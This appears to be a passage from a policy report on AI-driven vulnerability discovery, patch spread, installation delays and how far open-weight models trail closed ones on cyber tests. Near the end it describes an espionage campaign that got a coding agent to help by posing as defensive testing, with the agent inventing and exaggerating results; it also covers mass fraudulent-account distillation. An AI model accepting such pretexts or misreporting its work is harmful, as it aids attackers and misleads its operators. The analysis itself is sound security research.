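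The number of zero-days should fall if the Glasswing firms are finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, but so far it has not. Mosk points out that it may fall later, since attackers had developed most of the zero-days used that summer before the program launched. There are only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect within half a year.

Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, a program for managing virtual servers, since at least early September. Broadcom, which owns VMware and was one of the launch partners, released a fix more than two months later. Five months of access to the model had not enabled Broadcom to find the flaw before the attackers did, though one case is little evidence of how many others the model prevented.

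The attack data do support a more modest claim. Mosk finds no wave of attacks on slow updaters, which doubling the number of published flaws could have set off. A widely used system for predicting exploitation rated the extra flaws as dangerous as earlier ones, and public exploit code grew roughly in step with disclosures. Attackers had more to work with but did not visibly use it, perhaps because they can pursue only so many flaws at once.

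However, three months may be too short an observation period. Among exploited flaws in Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, the first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after publication. If attackers take as long to attack old, neglected installations of other products, the extra disclosures of 2026 could still cause harm in 2027.

### How the gains spread

A spillover is a security gain that reaches people who had no access to the model. The simplest kind is a fix to a product that people use everywhere. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anyone who updated Firefox got all of these fixes, whether or not their country had Glasswing members.

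Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites. An attacker could have set up a copy of a bank's site that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since repaired the flaw without needing their own access to the model.

Epoch AI (2026) counts the high- and critical-severity CVEs that 21 major organisations publish, including Microsoft, Google, Samsung and the Linux and Apache projects. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, their combined monthly record was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. An earlier edition, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), gave a larger proportional increase for June because it used lower totals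 for earlier months, which have since been revised upward.

Epoch AI's count shows how much reached the public and that the rise extended beyond the first Glasswing members. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 disclosures a month before the launch to 719 between June and September in Mosk's data, though whether it had joined by then is not public. Epoch AI's count has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from one model. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a similar rise for all software, with total CVEs 46% above forecast, and cautions that more known vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk.

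Many fixes pass through an intermediary before they reach a user. Organisations such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat assemble the separate projects that make up Linux into installable systems called distributions. Mosk finds that the extra flaws did not overwhelm these organisations' security teams, even though they did not have Mythos Preview. For flaws in Glasswing firms' software, the median time from publication to a distribution's fix stayed at one day. His figures rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share that distributions fixed within 90 days.

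Those figures cover flaws published up to July. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a slower case from the autumn. Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic employee, reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker can trigger remotely without a login. The kernel project fixed it in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest distributions, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. During those two weeks, anyone could study the public fix while users of both distributions waited for an official update. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw.

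Some of the benefit reached other vendors through outside researchers, who shifted their searches to those vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Once Glasswing firms began searching their own code with the model, outsiders had fewer flaws left to find and be paid for there. A researcher who had worked only on those firms' code now reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Researchers were no more likely than before to stop reporting altogether.

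These percentages represent a small number of disclosures. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code had each reported, on average, only one flaw in other non-Chinese vendors' products every four years or so. If all of them reported two and a half times as many, those vendors together would receive about 30 more disclosures a month. Part of the shift may also continue a trend that began in 2025. Since researchers work for bounties and public credit, they were probably more likely to move to another large vendor's products than to a land registry's software.

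### What stayed with the holders

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The 13 firms in Mosk's study each published about 36 extra flaws per month, or roughly 470 together. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to publish 10,000.

The true gap could be larger or smaller because the two figures measure different things. The 10,000 flaws come from more organisations but include only serious ones, while the 470 include flaws of every severity. The 470 figure also depends on Mosk's equal weighting of firms, whereas the simple before-and-after increase was more than 1,100 a month.

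The larger figure is also partly an estimate by the model and its users. Anthropic had outside experts check 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The experts found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. If the same were true of the partners' findings, about 6,200 would be serious flaws, still far more than the firms had disclosed.

The backlog has not obviously shrunk. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, though some of these may be minor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic had reported by early November were public, so most were still known only to Anthropic and those it had told. Only 217 were marked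 as fixed, but that count is probably too low, because VulnCheck also attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and a CVE usually comes with a fix.

OpenAI has unpublished knowledge of the same kind. In October, according to Hackaday, it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop system. The run cost about $1.2 million. OpenAI is reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. Until it finishes, it will know about weaknesses in computers around the world that the computers' owners don't know about.

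Early knowledge of a shared flaw stops being an advantage once the flaw is published and repaired. The benefit lasts longer when holders repair software that nobody else uses. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, were in systems at the core of its own service. It could repair those systems without publishing anything, which would explain why its number of CVEs hardly changed. JPMorganChase had no CVEs, although it may have repaired a great deal of its banking software. Mosk's count doesn't include such repairs, and they benefit nobody outside the company except its customers. The model also helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank that Anthropic does not name.

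Governments also have private software, such as tax systems and population registers. Repairs to Cloudflare's code or a bank's ledger do not fix these systems, so a government without access gets no spillover benefit for them.

### From firms to states

Mosk compares firms, so his results do not translate directly into the security of states. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a ministry in Beijing that runs Windows can install the repair as soon as one in Washington can. A shop in Lima with a router from Tenda, one of the Chinese firms in the study, is also affected by Tenda's exclusion, even though the exclusion was aimed at China. The gap Mosk measures therefore depends on which products people use, wherever they live.

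Mosk concludes that the security of a country's software will depend partly on the country's access to frontier models. That is plausible for China, which makes much of its own software, but less so for a state that imports nearly all of its software. The study also contains very little about firms in dependent states as a category. The only ones it counts separately are nine Russian firms, which added ten flaws to the whole year's data. Measuring the gap between states would require knowing which products each state runs and how quickly its users install updates, and Mosk's data include neither.

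Premise 4 was that the fixes, findings and substitute models that excluded states receive do not make up for their lack of access. For products made by the holders, the evidence mostly contradicts this. Excluded states received thousands of additional fixes without paying for them, and Linux distributions quickly passed on most of their fixes. For these products, excluded states remain at a disadvantage only while the holders alone know about a flaw.

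The premise is much stronger for a state's own software, because the state benefits only if it can search the code itself or pay somebody to do so. Products from barred vendors fall in between. Tenda's customers depend on what Tenda can find with weaker models and on outside researchers, whose credited finds in Chinese products rose from about 113 a month before the launch to 142 after it. How much a state loses by exclusion therefore depends on the software it runs. A small country that uses Windows, Firefox and Linux for nearly everything may lose little, while one that has built its own systems for taxes, health records and payments has much more code that nobody else will repair.

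## From access to protection: finding, fixing and installing

A government that runs its own tax and health software could gain a great deal from a model that searches it for flaws. But the search produces only a list of suspected flaws. Someone then has to check each one, write a fix, send it to every office that runs the software and install it there. This work takes people and money, and old systems slow it down.

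Even Mythos Preview's most serious findings included some false alarms. False alarms are frequent when nobody reviews the output of AI tools. Moody's Ratings (2026) warns that they can overwhelm security teams and distract them from real flaws. Reviewing a finding in a land registry's program requires someone who understands that program, and the contractor who wrote it may have retired.

The vendor fixes a shared product, but the state or its contractor has to fix national code. Murphy and Stone (2025) observed in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI systems struggled far more with reworking old code than with writing new code. They have probably improved at this, since many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by June 2026. Someone still has to make sure that a patch does not corrupt the registry's records.

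A fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches users. Murphy and Stone give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014 and let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. Owners of ordinary web servers could update quickly. But OpenSSL was also built into products such as industrial controllers and network firewalls, whose owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Products whose manufacturers had gone out of business never received a fix.

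Installing an update can also cause failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026). Administrators therefore test updates before installing them, which leaves their systems exposed for longer.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) estimated how much this delay matters with a simple product:

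*exploitable share = share of machines without the fix × share of flaws with a working exploit*

With the data available at the time, the share of exploitable machines peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. If attackers have a working exploit immediately, every machine without the fix is exploitable from the first day. In the analysis, installing fixes took much longer than developing them.

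### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted a second login step.

Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect may have been a reasonable bet. Criminals attack when they expect to gain more than they spend, and skilled attackers were scarce. Suppose an attack on a firm costs $10,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, which is less than the cost, so the attacker looks elsewhere. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the same firm becomes worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower costs by taking over work that needed trained people. They also expect it to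 remove some of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to recognise attackers, so more criminals would take the risk.

Their main case is Equifax, an American credit agency. On 6 March 2017 the Apache foundation announced a flaw in Struts, a component for building web applications. The US government warned Equifax, whose staff passed the warning on and within days thought they had patched every affected application, but they had missed an old one. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. The stolen records covered about 148 million Americans.

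Years earlier, auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and compile an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax knew about the flaw but didn't know everywhere it ran the faulty component, so earlier access to a flaw-finding model would not have solved this problem. AI can help with inventories by working out from network traffic which programs a company runs. But every company's network is different, and somebody has to connect the tool and act on what it finds.

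Murphy and Stone also argue that writing fixes faster would not help most organisations much. They cite Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws, which reported that vendors met its deadline for fixing 96.9% of the issues it found. That figure predates the surge in findings in 2026. In May 2026 Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, said he was particularly worried about open-source projects. He warned that traditional methods would not keep up with the number of discoveries, according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026). For projects that a few volunteers maintain, writing the fix may now be a bottleneck as well.

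### How far the reasoning carries over to states

The argument about obscurity only partly applies to states. A small manufacturer is one of millions of possible targets, whereas there are about 200 finance ministries and any attacker can find them. Criminals may still have passed over some poor states because they expected little ransom, and cheaper attacks change that calculation as they do for firms. Murphy and Stone's economics explain much less about espionage, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a ministry's files is not looking for a profit and had trained staff long before AI could help.

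The point about staff shortages applies better here. Murphy and Stone warn that a wave of attacks would leave everyone trying to hire the same few specialists at once, so money spent after an attack might buy little help. Governments compete for these people with banks and technology companies, often while offering only civil-service salaries. A poor state also competes with employers abroad, and may lose the specialists it has trained when it needs them most.

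States have different incentives from firms. When a company leaks its customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to let people sue careless companies and to subsidise security audits for small firms. A government has more reason than a company to care about its citizens' losses. But if it neglects its own systems, no higher authority can make it improve them or has a duty to pay for the work, though foreign aid may help.

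Organisations within a state also differ widely, as England's hospitals did during WannaCry. A country can have well-run banks and neglected hospitals, so "trailing-edge" describes parts of a state better than the whole. The banks are more likely to pass an AI developer's checks for access, but the hospitals need more help.

### How long installation takes in different countries

Moody's Ratings, which assesses how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, examined the networks of about 9,500 borrowers over two years for *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026). It counted only flaws that were visible from the internet and that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. The median time to fix them was 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks and 87 days for the others, according to *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*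 (Sivesind, 2026). Attackers began exploiting a newly published flaw after an average of 44 days in 2025.

The regional figures show how many organisations had old unfixed flaws, not how long they took to fix them. Japan and South Korea did worst. In Japan, 85% of non-financial companies had left a listed flaw unfixed, compared with 41% of financial ones. Australia and New Zealand did best, which Moody's attributes to central sharing of threat information and strict financial regulators. These differences remained when Moody's compared organisations of similar size.

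Wealth and technical skill do not guarantee quick repairs. South Korea has its own large open-weight model, yet many of its companies leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for months. Moody's blames slow modernisation and dependence on old systems for much of the problem in Japan. Patching is also harder for factories and utilities everywhere, since an operator cannot restart a refinery whenever an update arrives.

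Small firms that use patching software install updates faster. Acronis, a security company that sells such software, measured how long its customers' computers took to install Microsoft updates in the second half of 2025. SecurityBrief Asia's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026) reports a worldwide median of 7.7 days, with country medians ranging from about four days to nearly 15. Mexico was among the fastest, along with Germany, Britain and Spain. The slowest tenth of installations took 38.6 days or more. Few installations failed, and most of the delay came from restarts that users had postponed and from computers that were switched off or out of reach.

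The 7.7-day and 59-day figures measure different things. Acronis timed updates on individual computers whose owners had already bought a tool for installing them, while Moody's looked for dangerous flaws anywhere on a large organisation's visible network. One forgotten server barely affects the first measurement but can largely determine the second. Moody's found old flaws in 78% of the organisations with the largest networks and in 7.2% of those with the smallest.

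Some evidence suggests that the work is growing faster than the capacity to do it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The security company Qualys, which supplied data for that study, used another measure and found a steady median of nine days. But Mitchell's *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply* (2026) reports that the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. If half of the cases stay open for more than nine days, the number that do has grown from about 34 million to about 264 million.

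Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, looked at 30 months of worldwide scans and found that the number of exposed machines usually fell slowly. When the number dropped sharply, owners were retiring old machines, not updating them. In spring 2023, for instance, many vulnerable email servers disappeared at about the time Microsoft stopped supporting their software. Such scans are rough, and the service Kopriva used could detect fewer than a fifth of the flaws on CISA's list.

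Neither Sivesind nor SecurityBrief Asia gives figures for any low-income country. Mexico's result is a reason not to assume that poorer countries are always slower, but it covers small firms that use a commercial tool and doesn't include ministries that lack one.

### CISA's late access

Government bodies inside a producer state can also lack access and staff. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency meant to help secure everything from banks to power plants, did not have Mythos Preview, although other American agencies were already using it. CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts, though the acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire.

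CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June. A week later, the White House cyber office had still not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model, an official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) describes technology chiefs at other federal agencies who could not get the model or did not know how to use it to scan their networks. Anthropic had briefed some of them in May. The sources were anonymous, and the White House office did not comment.

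Some of these officials decided not to wait and worked with companies to speed up patching, get earlier notice of flaws and automate more of the repair work. One person told Defense One that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it.

By early July CISA was scanning government code with Mythos. Reuters' *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* cites two people who said the scans had found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how serious the vulnerabilities were or how much code the agency had searched, and the number found does not show how many were fixed.

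CISA's position in the spring was similar to that of a ministry in another country, except that the US government could arrange access with a US company and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act. In June it was planning a directive that would push those agencies to deal with the most urgent risks first.

### Using the head start

Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term differential access in 2025, argue that restricting a model only buys time. They compare it to a Covid-19 lockdown, which gave governments time to produce and distribute vaccines. China controlled the virus for two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many old people were unvaccinated, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Defenders would be similarly exposed if they had not repaired their systems by the time attackers got comparable models.

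They want governments to organise three kinds of work. The first is triage, or deciding whom to help first. They suggest giving priority to companies that protect many customers and to services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity.

Translation means turning a general model into a tool that a particular organisation can use. Engineers might test a water utility's tool on a digital copy of its control system, so that mistakes do not cut off the water supply. The American health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems. Distribution means getting such tools into use, for example by placing engineers in organisations that cannot hire their own.

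In June, Ee and Kraprayoon found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access to a model into protection. Anthropic's October programme, which sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, partly addresses this criticism. Ee and Kraprayoon also write that allies need tools and engineers as well as access, but they propose an American programme that extends to allies. Other states would have to do this work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

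Vendors did not take measurably longer to fix their products in 2026, which suggests that the organisations that install the fixes need the most help. Giving a security provider access to frontier AI helps these organisations only if the provider can install fixes for them. If it just sends them more alerts, it adds to the work of small teams, such as a hospital's two system administrators.

### Does the frontier distract from basic security?

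In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, worries that frontier models may draw too much attention and lead organisations to neglect basic measures, including secure logins, resistance to deceptive emails and proper checks on software suppliers. Breach data partly support her concern. According to Tenable, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches that Verizon studied. Most breaches therefore began in some other way, and finding more flaws does not stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

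But exploited flaws were also the most common way for attackers to get in. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves attention in some respects, and her main complaint is that a few people decide on access in private. Better logins and better flaw-finding also address different problems. A second login step can stop an intruder who has a stolen password, but it won't help anyone find a flaw that lets intruders into the tax system without a password.

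The objection is strongest where the same people have to do both jobs. A large bank can assign separate teams to Mythos and passwords, but a ministry with three security staff has to choose. If one of them spends a month checking a model's findings, a third of that month's basic work may go undone.

### Access or installation: a worked example

Such a ministry's best choice depends on how much of its software other states also run. In an invented example, two states each run software with 1,000 flaws, 800 in shared products and 200 in national code. The model finds 40% of the flaws in any code it scans, and every flaw it finds gets a fix. Companies with access scan the shared products for everyone, but only a state with access can scan its own national code.

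The state with access gets 400 fixes and installs 90% of them, which removes 360 flaws. The state without access gets only the 320 fixes for shared products and installs half of them, which removes 160 flaws. The other 160 flaws are now public and still unpatched on its machines.

Suppose the second state can make only one improvement. With access to the model, it would get 400 fixes, install half and remove 200 flaws. If it instead learned to install 90% of the fixes it already receives, it would remove 288. Access would remove more flaws if only 400 of the 1,000 flaws were in shared products.

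| Invented example: flaws removed | 800 shared, 200 national | 400 shared, 600 national |
|---|---|---|
| No access, installs 50% | 160 | 80 |
| Access, installs 50% | 200 | 200 |
| No access, installs 90% | 288 | 144 |
| Access, installs 90% | 360 | 360 |

The two improvements are equally good when the number of shared flaws *S* satisfies

0.9 × 0.4 × *S* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000

which gives *S* ≈ 556. The 0.4 cancels out, so a better model does not change the answer as long as it is equally good on both kinds of code. What matters is the current installation rate divided by the rate the state could reach, here 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%. If the shared part of its flaws is larger than that, the state should improve installation first. A state that installs only 20% of fixes now should do so even if just a quarter of its flaws are shared. One that already installs 80% should prefer access unless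 nearly nine-tenths are.

The example favors access by assuming that the state can repair every flaw the model finds in national code. If its programmers fix only half of those 80 flaws, access raises the total from 160 to 180 instead of 200. But access may be much quicker to get than better installation. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days, while replacing old systems and training staff can take years. A state might sensibly apply for access first even when better installation would eventually remove more flaws.

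Counting removed flaws also ignores the difference between a secret flaw and a public one. Before the model, the excluded state had 1,000 secret flaws. Afterwards it has 680 secret flaws and 160 public ones. If attackers are *k* times as likely to use a public flaw as a secret one, the state is worse off than before when

680 + 160*k* > 1,000

or when *k* is greater than 2. If it installed 90% of the fixes, only 32 public flaws would remain open, and *k* would have to exceed 10. Access without faster installation would leave all 160 public flaws open. Older research suggests that *k* can be far higher than 10, though Mosk has so far seen no wave of attacks on slow updaters. If such a wave comes, a state that installs half its fixes could end up less safe because other people found and repaired the flaws in its software.

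## How long the advantage lasts: open-weight models and attackers

The head start is the time between approved defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. AISI calls it preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It helps defenders only to the extent that vendors fix flaws and owners remove them from their own machines before it ends. A state that installs fixes slowly is in most danger once attackers have models that can turn those fixes into exploits.

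For one flaw on one machine, the owner is safe in time if

*f* + *r* + *i* < *H*

where *f* is the number of days defenders need to find the flaw once they have the model, *r* the days until the vendor publishes a fix, *i* the days until the owner installs it, and *H* the length of the head start.

Published medians give a rough idea of how long it takes to disclose and fix a flaw. Glasswing firms took 22 days from reserving a CVE number to publishing the flaw, and the large organisations that Moody's examined took 59 days to fix flaws used in ransomware attacks, for a total of 81 days. If the vendor instead uses all 135 days that Anthropic allows, and the owner takes the 87 days that Moody's found for other exploited flaws, the total is 222 days. A four-month head start is long enough for the faster case, but seven months is slightly too short for the slower one, and half of all owners take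 longer than the median. In early November, seven months after Glasswing began, only about a fifth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were public.

### Rival states, downloaders and criminals

The head start ends at different times for different attackers. A rival state can build a comparable model, copy one, steal one or rent one under a false name. Everyone else with enough computing power catches up as soon as a developer releases a comparable open-weight model. Criminals can rent, steal or download models, and they often don't need a frontier one. They can attack publicly known flaws on machines whose owners have not updated them with a much weaker model than they would need to find new flaws.

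Among attackers, it is hardest to estimate when rival states will catch up, because intelligence services do not publish their models. China's published models show only the minimum it can do. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* quotes Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives, as saying in June 2026 that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier models. He was arguing that federal agencies should use American models more widely, and he cited no test.

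His remark followed a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence agencies. They expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, whatever developers did to restrict them, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies cited no secret evidence, and CyberScoop notes that outside experts had been giving similar warnings. Most of the agencies' advice concerned old systems, slow patching and needless internet connections, which a government can work on without any AI model.

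### What the tests compare

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured exploit-writing by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty program and the patch that repairs it, and then builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage it reaches of 16 milestones, which range from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Starting from the patch puts the model in roughly the position of an attacker who studies an update that many owners have not installed.

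| Model | Developer | Parameters | CAISI, 8 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 57.2 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 40.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 38.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | – | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 21.4 | 24 |

Kimi K3's score comes from a later joint test by the British and American institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 also did slightly better in that test than in the earlier one, so Kimi K3's lead over it is about 8 points, not the 11 suggested by comparing the two columns. The score also makes Kimi K3 look closer to the best closed models than it was. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models reached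 it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. However, V8 is unusually well defended, and a model that fails there might still succeed against a council's website.

Both assessments tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores show what an approved defender might get and overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the same model. With an open-weight model, approved and ordinary users can do nearly the same things, because users can remove its safeguards. They may not even need to remove them, since GLM-5.2 never refused a request on ten ExploitBench tasks. An attacker without approval might do better with Kimi K3 than with a stronger closed model that blocks the work.

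The joint assessment also tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview in April. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two best completed the attack six and seven times.

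Mythos Preview had finished three of ten attempts in April. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would finish at most one of ten about 15% of the time, so the number of complete runs is not enough to conclude that Kimi K3 was worse. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Mosk gives AISI's averages as 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would put Kimi K3 near a model released five months before it. The test network had no defenders, no penalties for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target.

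The open-weight models seem to fall furthest behind in long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 showed comparable technical depth on limited tasks but solved none of the challenges that required a long chain of dependent steps. The difference may be small when it comes to finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

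This is good news for an excluded ministry that wants to search its own code, because searching one file for one error is a limited task. An attack requires more planning, because the attacker has to get in, move through the network and reach something valuable. But a skilled human can supply the planning that the model lacks, so this weakness protects a ministry better from novices than from a foreign intelligence service.

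### How many months behind

AISI estimates an open-weight model's lag by finding an older closed model with the same results and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

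Both of the older closed models came out before Mythos Preview. AISI called the April jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 one of the largest it had seen. It warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump.

In August, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reported that only those two, of the models it listed, scored higher on ExploitBench (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

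*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's independent comparison for Epoch AI, estimates a longer lag than AISI does. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equal would have been due in October or November 2026. The difference from AISI's lower figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again, because it may only reflect different tests.

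Closed models improved in the meantime. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no planted route. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

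When an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, the head start on the flaws that Mythos Preview can find ends. By then, approved users of Astra have a new head start on flaws that only Astra can find. An excluded state is therefore always some months behind, and how much this lag matters depends on how fast frontier models are improving. If the odds of a model completing a given attack double every three months, a six-month lag leaves the odds at a quarter of the frontier's. If they double every two months, the same lag leaves them at an eighth.

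Faster progress also leaves less time to install fixes. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", in the words of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The median in Moody's data is far longer, at 59 days, even though most of the borrowers it covers are richer than a small state's hospitals.

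### Copying a closed model

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of carefully chosen questions and training their own model on the answers. They need accounts with access to the stronger model but do not have to steal its parameters. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that the White House accused China in April 2026 of copying American models in this way on an industrial scale. Anthropic had named three Chinese companies that it said used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

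The figures come from a competitor, and they show the number of questions, not how much the copying helped. Graphistry went further and suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reports this as an unproven claim. The part about Opus 4.8 is doubtful because Mosk dates that model's release to 28 May and GLM-5.2's to 16 June, which leaves nineteen days to collect the answers, train on them and test the result.

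Gated access should make distillation harder, since a developer can monitor a few hundred vetted organisations more easily than millions of customers. Safeguards also help, because a copier learns little about exploits from a model that refuses to write them. That might be why Chinese models are closer to American ones on general coding than on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of general ability in coding and reasoning, so someone who copied those abilities might get some of that skill too. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 directly on security tasks, which doesn't require copying another model.

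Identity checks and regional blocks meant to prevent model copying also keep out honest users, such as security researchers in unsupported countries. American developers have started to share information about distillation with each other, which could let them target specific campaigns without blocking honest foreign users.

### Attackers who did not wait

In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and calls GTG-1002, the operators used an American commercial service through ordinary accounts, so they needed neither a Chinese frontier model nor a copied one. They got the coding agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski add that most of the other tools were unsophisticated and freely available, and that only a few of the roughly thirty attempted intrusions succeeded. The agent also produced exaggerated and invented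 results, so people had to check its work.

For any model that the public can buy, then, the head start over a determined state may be close to zero. A ban on Chinese-owned customers stops a company that applies under its own name but does much less to stop spies. Closed models still have an advantage, because Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring the service it ran on. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer could not have monitored the work or cut off access.

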